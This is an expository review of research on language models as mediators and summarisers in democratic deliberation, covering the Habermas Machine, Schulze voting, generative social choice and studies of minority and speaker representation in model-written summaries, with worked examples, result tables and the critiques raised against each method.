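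Bakker and colleagues tested whether people agreed with the statements just because they were well written, by leaving out one or two members' opinions without telling anyone. The excluded members agreed less with the result, by 0.47 points on a seven-point scale, but rated its quality about the same. The statements therefore did reflect the opinions used to write them. The difference is small, perhaps because an excluded member often shared views with someone whose opinion the model had received.

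Changing α made no reliable difference. Statements chosen for the highest average approval satisfied the least happy member about as well as statements chosen to favor that member. Bakker and colleagues point out that the statements already took minority views into account, and the 16 candidates may also have been too similar for the formula to matter.

### From opinions to a revised statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, kept the two models, replaced the average with an election and added a round of criticism. One question takes a group about 15 minutes:

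1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private. The average length was 65 words.
2. The first model writes many candidate statements from all the opinions.
3. The reward model predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. A fixed voting rule merges the predicted rankings to decide which statements the group sees.
5. The members rank those statements themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
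6. Each member writes a private critique of the winner.
7. The system writes new candidates using the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques, and the two elections take place again.
8. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The members never talk to one another or read one another's opinions. Human mediators sometimes work this way too, meeting each side separately before making a proposal.

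*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) names the Schulze method as the voting rule. This method compares statements two at a time. Suppose Priya, Tom and Ruth are discussing speed limits, and the reward model predicts these levels of agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Priya | Tom | Ruth | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: lower the limit on every road | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3.3 | 1 |
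| Y: lower it near schools only | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3.7 | 2 |
| Z: keep the limits and enforce them better | 3 | 7 | 4 | 4.7 | 3 |

The Schulze method uses only the order of the scores in each person's column. Tom and Ruth rank Y above X, and Priya and Ruth rank Y above Z, so Y beats each of the others by two votes to one. A statement that beats every other one wins, so the group gets Y.

The 2022 version would have chosen Z from the same predictions, whether it used the average or the lowest score. Tom's 7 raises Z's average a lot, but a ranking records only that he puts Z first. Tessler and colleagues (2026) prefer rankings because one person's 7 may not mean the same as another's, and because a participant could gain influence by exaggerating. The drawback is that a strong objection counts no more than a mild one. Priya and Ruth, who each prefer Y to Z by one point, outvote Tom, who prefers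 Z by five.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others. In a group of seven, statement A might beat B by 5 to 2, B beat C by 5 to 2, and C beat A by 4 to 3. The Schulze method then scores each chain of wins by its weakest link. The chain from A through B to C has a strength of 5, and C's direct win over A has a strength of 4, so A finishes ahead of C. A also finishes ahead of B, because its direct win over B has a strength of 5 and the chain from B through C to A has a strength of only 4. With three people and three statements, every win in such a cycle has the same strength, so the result is a tie.

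The Schulze method also handles near-duplicate statements, which language models often write. If the list contained two almost identical versions of Y, counting only first choices could split Y's supporters between them. Under the Schulze method, each version would still beat X and Z.

### The comparison with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people in the UK across all their experiments. To compare it with human mediators, they recruited 439 people for 75 groups of six. One randomly chosen member of each group acted as mediator, after some training, and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The others saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

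That is a modest lead over amateurs. A professional mediator might have done better, and this test had no critique round, in which a good mediator could have responded to objections. Tessler and colleagues attach more importance to speed, since the system needs seconds where people needed several minutes. The system's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to people's 105, and length raised the ratings. The lead in endorsement remained after they controlled for length.

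Another 155 people who had not taken part in the discussions rated the statements. They found the machine's clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The summary printed with the paper nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the system's advantages. The closest support for this is that these raters thought the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

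The critiques improved the statements. In three main groups of participants, 1,692 people in all, members preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. People may like a text more simply because they have worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran a further test with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but only one version of the system used them, and groups ranked that version's statements higher.

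### How far opinions moved

Before and after each session, members said how much they agreed with positions such as "taxes are too high". Tessler and colleagues measured division as the percentage of members on one side minus the percentage on the other. A group split four to one scores 60, and one split three to two scores 20.

This score rose by 6 to 9 points on average. It rises by 40 points when one member of a group split three to two changes sides, so the average rise equals about one such change in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups in the first set of participants rose from 23% to 39%.

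Opinions didn't converge when 372 people read and rated one another's views instead of group statements. But they converged even in discussions where the human mediator's statement had won, which suggests that any good shared text may bring opinions closer together, whoever writes it.

The citizens' assembly test used 200 people chosen to match the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies normally hear. Agreement within groups increased again. Different groups also tended to move in the same direction on five of the questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

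Groups might move together because they find the same arguments convincing or because the model nudges them all the same way. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how far a group's statements leaned toward a position and how far its members moved toward it. This is evidence against a nudge but doesn't rule one out. Every group in the assembly used the system, so we don't know what the same people would have concluded after an hour of thinking on their own.

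### Majority and minority before and after the critiques

To see whose views the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues used a text encoder, which turns a piece of writing into a list of numbers. For each question, they found the direction in these numbers that separates agreement from disagreement, and gave every opinion and statement a position on that line. They then estimated the weight *w* that best fits

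statement = w × minority + (1 − w) × majority

where the last two terms are the positions of the two sides' opinions. If the minority stands at 0 and the majority at 10, a statement at 7.1 gives the minority a weight of 0.29.

Minorities made up 29% of the members on average. Their weight was exactly 0.29 in the first statements and rose to 0.36 in the revised ones. A weight of 0.36 would put the statement at 6.4. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, so the minority has more to criticise and the revision moves toward the minority's view.

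Many members of the majority also preferred the revised statement. Even if every minority member preferred it, about half of the majority must have done so too for the overall preference to reach 64% to 68%.

Whether a weight of 0.36 for the minority is too high depends on what the group wants. It exceeds the minority's share of the members, but a group that needs a text everyone can accept may have good reason to give dissenters more weight. The training objective rewards predicted endorsement and doesn't specify whether the minority's weight should be proportional or higher. The extra weight came from the critiques.

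A weakness of the measure is that it yields the same weight whether a statement lands in the middle of the line because it takes up the minority's argument or because it is so vague that it drops both sides' arguments.

Although a minority could get more than its share of the text, opinions tended to move toward the majority. In discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% of cases and the minority in 20% to 26%. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because random changes of mind would tend to shrink majorities, which have more members to lose.

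### Where endorsement and good representation can part

The developers wanted statements that represent a group fairly and help it deliberate, but they used members' endorsement as a proxy for these goals when they trained the system. The first election is even less direct because it uses predicted endorsement. Members can correct a bad prediction when they rank the statements themselves, but only among the statements they are shown.

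The reward model's predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words, according to the 2026 paper. These people would have an equal vote in the simulated election, but it would be of little use to them if the model predicted it incorrectly.

People can also approve of a statement simply because it is well written. Bakker and colleagues found that their best system received more "excellent" ratings for quality, and they could not fully separate this from agreement. In the 2024 study, participants said in 67% of cases that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion, but in 60% of cases they said that their view had not changed. So in at least 27% of cases, participants preferred the group statement to their own even though they said their view was the same. The statement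 may have expressed their view better than they could, or they may have liked its polish and overlooked what it left out.

The Habermas Machine cannot check facts, so if all five members of a group believe something false, they may give a high rating to a statement that repeats it.

Vague statements are easy to endorse, but in small groups outside raters found the system's statements more informative than the human ones. Tessler and colleagues expect vagueness to be more of a problem in very large groups, where optimising for endorsement might produce short, bland statements.

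Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes choosing statements by a broader score:

α · endorsement + β · coverage + γ · diversity − δ · erasure

Coverage measures how closely some part of the statement matches each cluster of opinions. Diversity does the same for minority clusters only, and erasure penalizes leaving out important critiques. Facilitators and participants' representatives would agree on limits for the four weights before the discussion. Zaghouani has not yet tested the proposal with a group. The new terms are also proxies, because they rely on text similarity, and a sentence can be very similar to one that says the opposite.

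### The dispute over consensus

Some critics think a mediator shouldn't look for agreement at all, and a broader score would not satisfy them. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whose moral views it includes. According to Zaghouani's summary, Volpe argues that the machine is based on a misreading of Habermas, who did not want people to steer discussion toward consensus. On this view, deliberation should let people reason and decide for themselves, and a system that searches for the most acceptable wording may cut that short.

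In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the machine's design contains a theory of democracy. Its designers chose what the system should maximise, whose ratings it should learn from and how it should combine them, and each choice implies a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández thinks this design narrows what counts as political, oversimplifies deliberation and gives people a secondary role. The last criticism fits the protocol well, because participants write, rank and criticise but can't ask each other questions.

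The 2026 paper answers such objections mainly by making the goal less demanding. It uses "common ground" to mean claims that people accept for a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. A statement could report that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and so set the agenda for a vote or a negotiation. Members might also accept a result because they consider the process fair. In each case, the statement is a proposal that they can change or reject.

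This answers Volpe better as a plan than as a description of the tested system. The system's training rewarded statements that recorded a disagreement only when members happened to endorse them. A developer could test the looser goal by rewarding statements that members on both sides accept as an accurate account of their dispute.

The two sides disagree less about the politics of design than they seem to. The 2026 paper accepts that designers must decide what fairness means, and argues that a separate voting rule makes the decision visible and adjustable. A designer could change the rule to give minorities more influence, for example. But when Bakker and colleagues changed their formula, the results stayed much the same. A voting rule can only choose among the statements it receives, and the 2024 system removed exact duplicates but did nothing else to make the statements cover a range of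 views. Much of the political choice may therefore be made in the model that writes the candidate statements, where it is harder to see.

The 2026 paper also acknowledges that private mediation loses some of the trust, empathy and reciprocity that people can build face to face, though participants may speak more freely. In surveys after the 2024 sessions, participants mostly felt that they had influenced the result and almost never felt pressured to adopt a view. The paper suggests that a human facilitator could edit the machine's drafts before the group sees them. *Computation and Deliberation*, an article in Communications of the ACM, proposes a similar role for AI. It calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

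Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, argue more broadly that treating AI as a fix for deliberation takes the politics out of it. The experiments can't settle this, because no policy depended on what the groups wrote. Tessler and colleagues themselves ask whether people would take part in good faith if something real were at stake. For instance, a participant who learned how the system responds could exaggerate their opinion to move the statement toward their view.

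### Models that write the critiques

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to stand in for participants by writing their critiques of draft statements. They used data from 1,662 Habermas Machine discussions involving 2,290 people, and tested the models on people and questions not included in the training.

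They argue that a representative doesn't have to write what the person would have written. It only has to lead the group to an equally good result for that person:

error = difference between (expected value of the final statement with the person's own critique) and (expected value with the representative's critique)

One participant, for example, supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. A trained model with 1 billion parameters wrote a critique saying only that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances well, while one with 30 billion parameters included the warning. By this definition, even the first critique would be good enough if the final statement turned out just as well for the participant.

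Critiques from untrained models led to clearly worse statements. Critiques from trained models caused little or no loss in quality, whether they replaced one member's critique or everyone's. However, another model, rather than people, estimated the statements' value by predicting agreement, so the test used one proxy for human responses to evaluate another.

Replacing a single member is also an easy test for a representative to pass. Jarrett and colleagues noticed that the mediator tends to disregard critiques that differ sharply from the rest. If the mediator would have ignored the real person's objection, a representative that raises no objection will look accurate. This tendency also qualifies the finding about minority weight, since a higher average weight for minorities doesn't guarantee that a lone dissenter has any influence. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for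 simulations and do not recommend them as substitutes for people in real decisions.

### Habermolt and absent users

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) deployed AI representatives for real people on a public website. An AI agent interviews each user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those it judges it has enough information about. It writes an opinion for the user, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements that others have proposed. The Schulze method picks the current winning statement, which can change whenever someone joins or edits something. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions.

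The agents' opinions were suspiciously similar. Within a discussion, opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average text similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same phrase. Opinions were no more distinctive when notes were longer or when users could bring agents from outside the site, which presumably ran on a wider range of models. The agents may be repeating the model's default opinion on a topic when their notes contain little about it. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who complete one may differ from other users.

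Habermolt also provides a test of the worry about bland statements. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using ten of the site's discussions. Two judge models estimated how ready each statement was to be put into practice, and how often each agent's user would prefer it to a statement that a single model had written from all the opinions. These are the results for two of the methods.

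| | Preferred (GPT-5.4 mini as judge) | Preferred (Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge) | Practical detail, 1 to 5 (GPT, Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own method | 62% | 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that there is a tradeoff between representing everyone and saying something practical. A statement that names an actor or a deadline includes a position that some people will reject. Results from the GPT judge strongly support this conclusion, but in results from the Claude judge, the more specific statement lost very little support. Asking the users themselves would show which judge is more accurate.

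Users can correct anything their agent has written, and the site sends them a weekly email with an action to review. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. Correcting the notes changes only what the agent writes in future, so opinions it has already submitted stay in the count unless the user finds and fixes each one.

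### A mediator among simulated lawmakers

Gudiño-Rosero reported an experiment in which language models played both the mediator and the participants. GPT-4o mini simulated 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties, using records of their votes and speeches from 2003 to 2023. The topics were 12 proposals that went to popular votes from 2024 onward. Each simulated lawmaker wrote a position that had to match the real lawmaker's vote on the proposal. A newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then acted as mediator within each party. It wrote four short statements, the simulated lawmakers rated and criticised them, and the mediator revised the best-rated one. This went on for five rounds.

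Gudiño-Rosero grouped each party's lawmakers into factions by their voting records and counted a faction as covered if its average rating of a statement reached 3.75 out of 5. Coverage is the share of factions covered, so small and large factions count equally. The same simulated lawmakers also rated the party's official press release on each proposal. The table shows how often the mediator's statements clearly covered more factions than the press releases did, and how well the simulated lawmakers' ratings of the press releases matched ratings based on the real lawmakers' speeches about the same proposals.

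| Party | Mediator clearly ahead | Correlation with speech-based ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 0.54 |
| FDP (liberal) | 9 of 10 | 0.43 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 0.25 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 0.22 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | not reported |

The gains were weaker for the two socially conservative parties. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that conservative lawmakers may hold more varied views, or may describe the world as it is more often than they call for a policy, which would make their positions harder to extract from a speech. Bias in the model's training data may also explain the difference.

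The second column also weakens some of the good results. The mediator did very well for The Centre, but that party's simulated lawmakers matched the speeches poorly, so their approval is weak evidence of what the real members would think. When Gudiño-Rosero used ratings based on speeches throughout, The Centre's result remained strong at 6 of 7, while the FDP's fell to 3 of 7.

The comparison also favours the mediator, which had five rounds of feedback from the same simulated lawmakers who then scored its work, whereas the parties wrote their press releases for voters and often wanted to appear united. Gudiño-Rosero also notes that a statement blending every faction's concerns into one voice can score well on coverage while hiding the disagreements that voters would need to see when choosing a party. The study therefore recommends that future versions of the mediator state the party's position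 and list the points on which its lawmakers disagree.

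## Statements and summaries that stand for hundreds of people

In a group of five, each member can check whether a draft statement includes their point. A 300-word summary of 300 opinions has one word per person, so the model has to merge or drop most points. Someone whose argument is missing would have to read the other 299 opinions to tell whether hardly anyone shared it or the model overlooked it. If the argument does appear, the model may have taken it from someone else's opinion. Zaghouani proposes recording which opinions a summary draws on and giving participants a way to contest the result. Without such a record, only a systematic test can show whose opinions a model tends to leave out.

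### Summaries of 300 and 1,000 opinions

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this with ten questions on topics such as tariffs, tipping and vaccination. For each question, 300 people in the US wrote an opinion. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated one summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. They also compared it with a second summary.

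The researchers used most of these ratings to train a small language model as a judge. It takes one opinion and one summary and outputs a score from 0 to 1 for each of the four qualities. On new examples, its scores for representation correlated at 0.47 with people's ratings, compared with 0.37 for GPT-5 given five examples. The judge's correlation fell to 0.20 on two new topics, so it may be of little use to a city whose question is on a topic outside the training data.

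The judge then scored summaries by 18 models, from Qwen3 0.6B to GPT-5 and Grok 4. Their overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62. Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

To test how well the summaries represented minority opinions, the researchers identified those opinions in two ways. In the first, they collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether their view differed from that of most people in the US. Summaries represented those who said yes less well than the others, by up to 0.08 on the tariff question and by about 0.02 on a question about how AI had changed their lives.

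The second method automatically sorted the opinions by stance or, for open-ended questions, by theme. Within each group, it used a text encoder to flag the opinions that were most isolated from their neighbours, such as an argument that tariffs help restart conversations about race. On the same two questions, summaries scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on representing these opinions.

The two methods mostly flagged different people, with only about 9% of everyone flagged appearing in both groups. Many people who felt they were in a minority had written fairly common opinions, such as being unsure about tariffs. Someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha had written a very unusual opinion but didn't feel they were in a minority.

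Neither method identifies the smaller side in a dispute. On yes-or-no questions, the automatic method searched for unusual reasoning within each side, so its results don't show whether a summary underrepresents, say, the 30% who oppose a policy for ordinary reasons.

### What a ratio of 34.4 means

The researchers extended the automatic method to all ten topics, with 300 opinions per topic. On average, the flagged opinions scored 0.0364 lower on representation than the rest. As a control, they picked the same proportion of opinions at random, and these scored only 0.0011 lower. They report that the first gap is 34.4 times the second.

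The ratio shows that chance is a poor explanation for the gap, which also appeared in every model, at 0.031 to 0.040. It does not mean that summaries represent minority opinions 34 times worse. Randomly chosen opinions should score the same as the rest on average, so the control gap would be close to zero in any large test, and dividing by it gives a large and unstable ratio. With the same summaries, a control gap of 0.0005 would have given a ratio of 73, and a control gap of 0.002 would have given 18.

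The gap of 0.0364 is a better measure of the size of the bias. One point on the raters' scale from 1 to 5 equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the gap is about 0.3 of a rating point. That is modest, but it is half the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models. All the models had a similar gap, so switching models would not have helped much.

Some of the gap may be justified, since a short summary of how AI has changed people's lives probably shouldn't include a sentence about kombucha. The prompt asked only for an overall summary, so each model used its own default for how much space to give a rare view. The judge may also underrate the coverage of unusual opinions because its training data contained few similar ones, and the researchers did not ask the people who wrote the flagged opinions to rate the summaries.

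### Who goes missing from European Parliament summaries

Parliamentary debates allow a stricter test, because each speech has a named speaker whom the summary should credit. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, which contained 1,242 speeches.

Standard measures of summary quality compare the summary with the whole debate and can fail to detect that a speaker was left out. In a made-up debate about spending on doughnuts, a summary that omitted one of the three speakers scored 0.71 on one such measure, while a fair paraphrase scored only 0.62. Cunningham and colleagues therefore scored each speaker separately. They had another model, Qwen3, reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, then measured how closely the reconstruction matched the original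 speech. A speaker missing from the summary scores about 0. With this method, the paraphrase scored 0.56 and the summary with the missing speaker scored 0.51. Human annotators judged the reconstructions accurate 96% of the time.

Speaking order had the largest effect. The next table gives the study's regression-predicted scores for speakers at the start, middle and end of a debate. In the ordinary method, the model summarises the whole debate at once. The stepwise method worked best of the remedies the researchers tested.

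| | Ordinary: start | Middle | End | Stepwise: start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With the ordinary method, the Claude models favoured early speakers, while Phi-4 and Gemma favoured the last ones and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 covered speakers much more evenly. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not change these patterns, and it lowered GPT-5's score for a speaker in the middle from 0.42 to 0.28.

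The stepwise method first summarises each speech under fixed headings: the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and the proposals. It then merges these summaries heading by heading and combines the results into a summary of the debate. This made the scores more even for every model, though for the Claude models part of the improvement came from representing the first speakers less well. A shorter version that skipped the merging by heading made the bias worse in the two smallest models. For Phi-4, the predicted score of the last speaker rose from 0.19 to 0.55, while the score for the middle of the debate stayed at 0.08.

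Speakers also scored lower if their language had fewer Wikipedia articles, a count the researchers used as a rough guide to how much training text exists in that language. This effect was smaller than the effect of speaking order in every model, and the stepwise method did not remove it. It appeared even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, so how well the models process these languages can't fully explain it. The translations may have lost some content, and the tool that compared the reconstructions with the original speeches is less reliable in these languages.

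The Claude models' summaries included more of what left-of-centre speakers said. The difference came from leaving out other parties' points more often rather than misreporting them. Phi-4 showed a similar lean only with the stepwise method, because its ordinary summaries left out so many speakers that no party difference was visible. Cunningham and colleagues present the language and party effects in charts but do not give figures for the gaps.

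The study of public opinions found no consistent order effect when GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 30B summarised up to 1,000 comments. This may be because many anonymous comments make the same point, so a model that skips one in the middle can still pick up the point from another. That kind of repetition is missing for a speech, or for a comment from the only person to raise a problem.

### A short list of statements instead of one summary

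A single text for everybody has to blend opposing views or choose between them. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposed a short list of statements instead, each representing an equal share of the people. In this procedure, a language model writes statements for groups of participants and predicts how highly each participant would rate any statement.

Suppose six residents have described their views on cars in the town centre. The list should have two statements, so each stands for three people. The table shows how the residents would rate three possible statements on a scale from 0 to 6.

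| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Third-highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: close the centre to cars | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Q: try a few car-free Sundays | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| R: keep the roads and add parking | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The first round has three steps:

1. The procedure asks the model for the statement that three residents would rate as highly as possible, which means the one with the best third-highest rating. This is P.
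2. The model predicts how each resident would rate P.
3. The procedure assigns P to the three residents with the highest predictions, residents 1 to 3, and takes them out of the next round.

In the second round, only the ratings from residents 4 to 6 count. The third-highest of these is 3 for Q and 4 for R, so R takes the last place on the list. Q has the highest average rating of the three statements and would probably win as a single consensus statement, but the list shows the disagreement instead.

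Fish and colleagues proved a guarantee for *n* people and *k* statements that they call balanced justified representation. If all members of a group of at least *n*/*k* people would rate some statement at least 5, then at least one of them rates their assigned statement at least 5. The same holds for every other rating level, and the statement they all rate highly can be any that someone could write.

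Suppose a group could make this complaint, and consider the round in which the procedure first assigned a statement to one of its members. The whole group was still available in that round, so a statement existed that enough people would rate at least 5. The model was asked for the best such statement, so everyone assigned to its choice must rate it at least 5, including that member, which contradicts the complaint.

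The proof assumes that the model finds the best statement among all possible ones and predicts every rating correctly. If it fails to find a statement that a group would have loved, the guarantee no longer holds, and the output will not show it.

Under this standard, even a perfect model would leave some people unprotected. On a list of five statements, a minority of 15% is too small to have a claim, and a larger group has no complaint if at least one of its members is satisfied.

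A model can't read everyone's views at once when a group is very large. Fish and colleagues proved that reading small subsets isn't enough in the worst case. But if opinions follow some structure, such as a few underlying dimensions, a random sample is very probably enough, and it doesn't need to grow with the population.

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* offers a way to avoid model-written text altogether.

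In this 2026 study, the list consists of opinions that participants wrote themselves, so no model rewords them. The researchers point out that justified representation, a weaker and more common guarantee, would not be enough, because two very popular opinions might satisfy it on a list of seven, and any opinions could then fill the other five places.

### How far real models fall short of the guarantee

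Fish and colleagues tested both of the model's tasks with GPT-4o, using 100 US residents' detailed answers about abortion. Its predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two actual ratings differed, it correctly predicted which was higher 86.7% of the time. It was poor at finding groups of people who might agree, so the researchers used a clustering program for most of that work and had GPT-4o write a statement for each group.

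The resulting list had three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 of them to each statement in the way that gave the highest ratings. Eighty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

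A simpler method, in which GPT-4o read all the answers and wrote five statements directly, did nearly as well, with 78 people giving one of the top two ratings. Matching helps both lists because each person rates a statement chosen to suit them. The researchers also checked whether any statement on one list would give people matched to the other list grounds for complaint. The largest group with such grounds had 5 people for the procedure's list and 9 for the simpler method's list, while a violation would have required a group of 20.

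Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, replaced the assumption of a perfect model with a guarantee that weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. Suppose the model's predicted ratings are wrong by at most β points, and its statements win at least a share γ of the supporters that the best statement would. Ignoring errors in statement length and target ratings, a group can complain only if it is at least 1/γ times the usual size and its members' assigned statements fall more than 2β points short. With β = 1 and γ = 0.8, the group must be at least 25% larger than usual and the shortfall must exceed two points. But β is the largest error, and the average error in the abortion test was already close to one point.

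The sequel also replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit, which lets small minorities claim a short statement. With 80 people and a limit of 160 words, each person's share is two words, so a group of eight can claim a statement of 16 words.

In tests on drug reviews and on residents' suggestions for Bowling Green, Kentucky, the new procedure scored higher on average than four simpler methods. The researchers also compared each list with 100 other statements the model had written. Between 5% and 19% of these gave some group grounds for complaint about the new procedure's lists, compared with 13% to 68% for the simpler methods. GPT-4o supplied all the ratings, so the results don't show how the people themselves would have rated the statements.

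Fish and colleagues suggest having participants rate the finished list along with statements that other participants wrote. The organisers would adopt the list only if none of those statements gave a large enough group grounds for complaint. This check doesn't rely on the model's predictions, and it would let people detect a poor list without reading every opinion.

### The model as agenda setter

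Blair and Larson (2026), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, argue that existing methods let the model influence the result by deciding which options reach a vote. The Habermas Machine applies a fair voting rule only after the model has written the candidate statements, and generative social choice assumes that the model found the best statement. In both cases, nobody can see which compromises the model passed over or which parts of people's opinions it emphasised. The check that Fish and colleagues propose helps only if a participant has written a better statement.

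To fix this, Blair and Larson apply a fairness rule while the model is writing the text. A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability. For each participant, they prompt a copy of the model with that person's opinion and treat its probabilities as the person's preferences. In their example, one person wants solar power, the other wants nuclear, and the statement begins "We should".

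| Continuation | Solar supporter | Nuclear supporter | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.56 |
| go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| invest in clean energy, prioritizing solar | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 0.14 |
| wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The rule picks the text with the best score for the least satisfied person. In this example, that is the diverse portfolio. Real statements have too many possible continuations to compare all of them, so beam search keeps only the four most promising partial texts at each step. Finite lookahead instead explores a few tokens ahead before choosing the next one, which can help when a good compromise starts with a controversial phrase and qualifies it afterwards.

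Blair and Larson also describe a version that draws a statement at random, with the probabilities set to maximise the product of everyone's expected scores. They prove that no group could use its proportional share of the probability to do better for its members. They have no such proof for the search methods, which produce a single statement.

### Results of the search

Blair and Larson tested the search on three questions from the Habermas Machine data, with Llama 3.1 8B as the writer. They measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text, using the copy of the model that stood in for the least satisfied participant. Lower perplexity is better, and a value of 3 means that predicting each token was, on average, as uncertain as picking among three equally likely options.

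Beam search scored 2.87, finite lookahead 4.18, and picking the best of four ordinary drafts 6.35. A version of the Habermas Machine built on the same Llama model scored 9.67, and the original Habermas Machine's statements scored 15.69. The last figure is hard to interpret because a different model wrote those statements, and Llama may assign low probability to text in any other model's style.

The comparison also favours the search methods because they choose tokens by the same measure used to score the result. That measure is a rough proxy for agreement. Blair and Larson describe its correlation with people's actual ratings as still somewhat low in a separate test with 42 people's opinions on abortion.

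Perplexity may also reward general statements, since they are easier to predict. In the 2025 version of the paper's test with 41 opinions from Bowling Green, beam search had the best score, 3.29, with a statement about housing, transport, mental health, roads and inclusion. The Habermas version had the worst, 14.08, with a statement that mentioned traffic cameras, arts education, tenants' rights and support for refugees. A resident who had asked for traffic cameras might well prefer the Habermas statement.

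The 2025 version also reports tests in which Gemma 2 9B wrote the statements and other models judged them. Llama measured the statements' perplexity, and GPT-4.1 ranked the six methods' statements on behalf of each participant. The last column shows the average of the worst rank assigned for any participant, where 1 is best and 6 is worst.

| | Perplexity (Llama) | Worst rank (GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|
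| Best of 50 drafts | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 drafts | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Beam search | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Habermas version, 5 candidates | 12.48 | 5.40 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.49 | 5.80 |

Here, writing 50 drafts and keeping the one that best suited the least satisfied person beat both search methods. Choosing a draft to suit that person seems to help, but searching token by token may add little.

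The search also leaves the model with considerable control over the agenda, because the model generates the tokens that the search can choose from, and copies of the same model estimate what each participant would like. If the model misrepresents an unusual opinion, the search will protect the wrong view. Blair and Larson recommend treating the statements as material for further discussion, not as binding decisions, until researchers understand the methods better.

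## Mediators that shift the outcome toward their own or their operator's view

Suppose a council uses a model to guide groups of residents discussing a street, and these groups ask for more cycle paths than similar groups without the model. Three explanations are easy to confuse. Training may have biased the model towards cycle paths, even under neutral instructions. The council, as the operator, may have written a preference for them into the system prompt. Or neither the model nor the council may favour them, and the shift may come from how the model summarises, for instance because it keeps repeating the one proposal that stands out.

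The council can delete its own sentence from the prompt and replace a model that favours one view. Summarising could still shift the outcome after both changes, because every summariser has to choose what to repeat.

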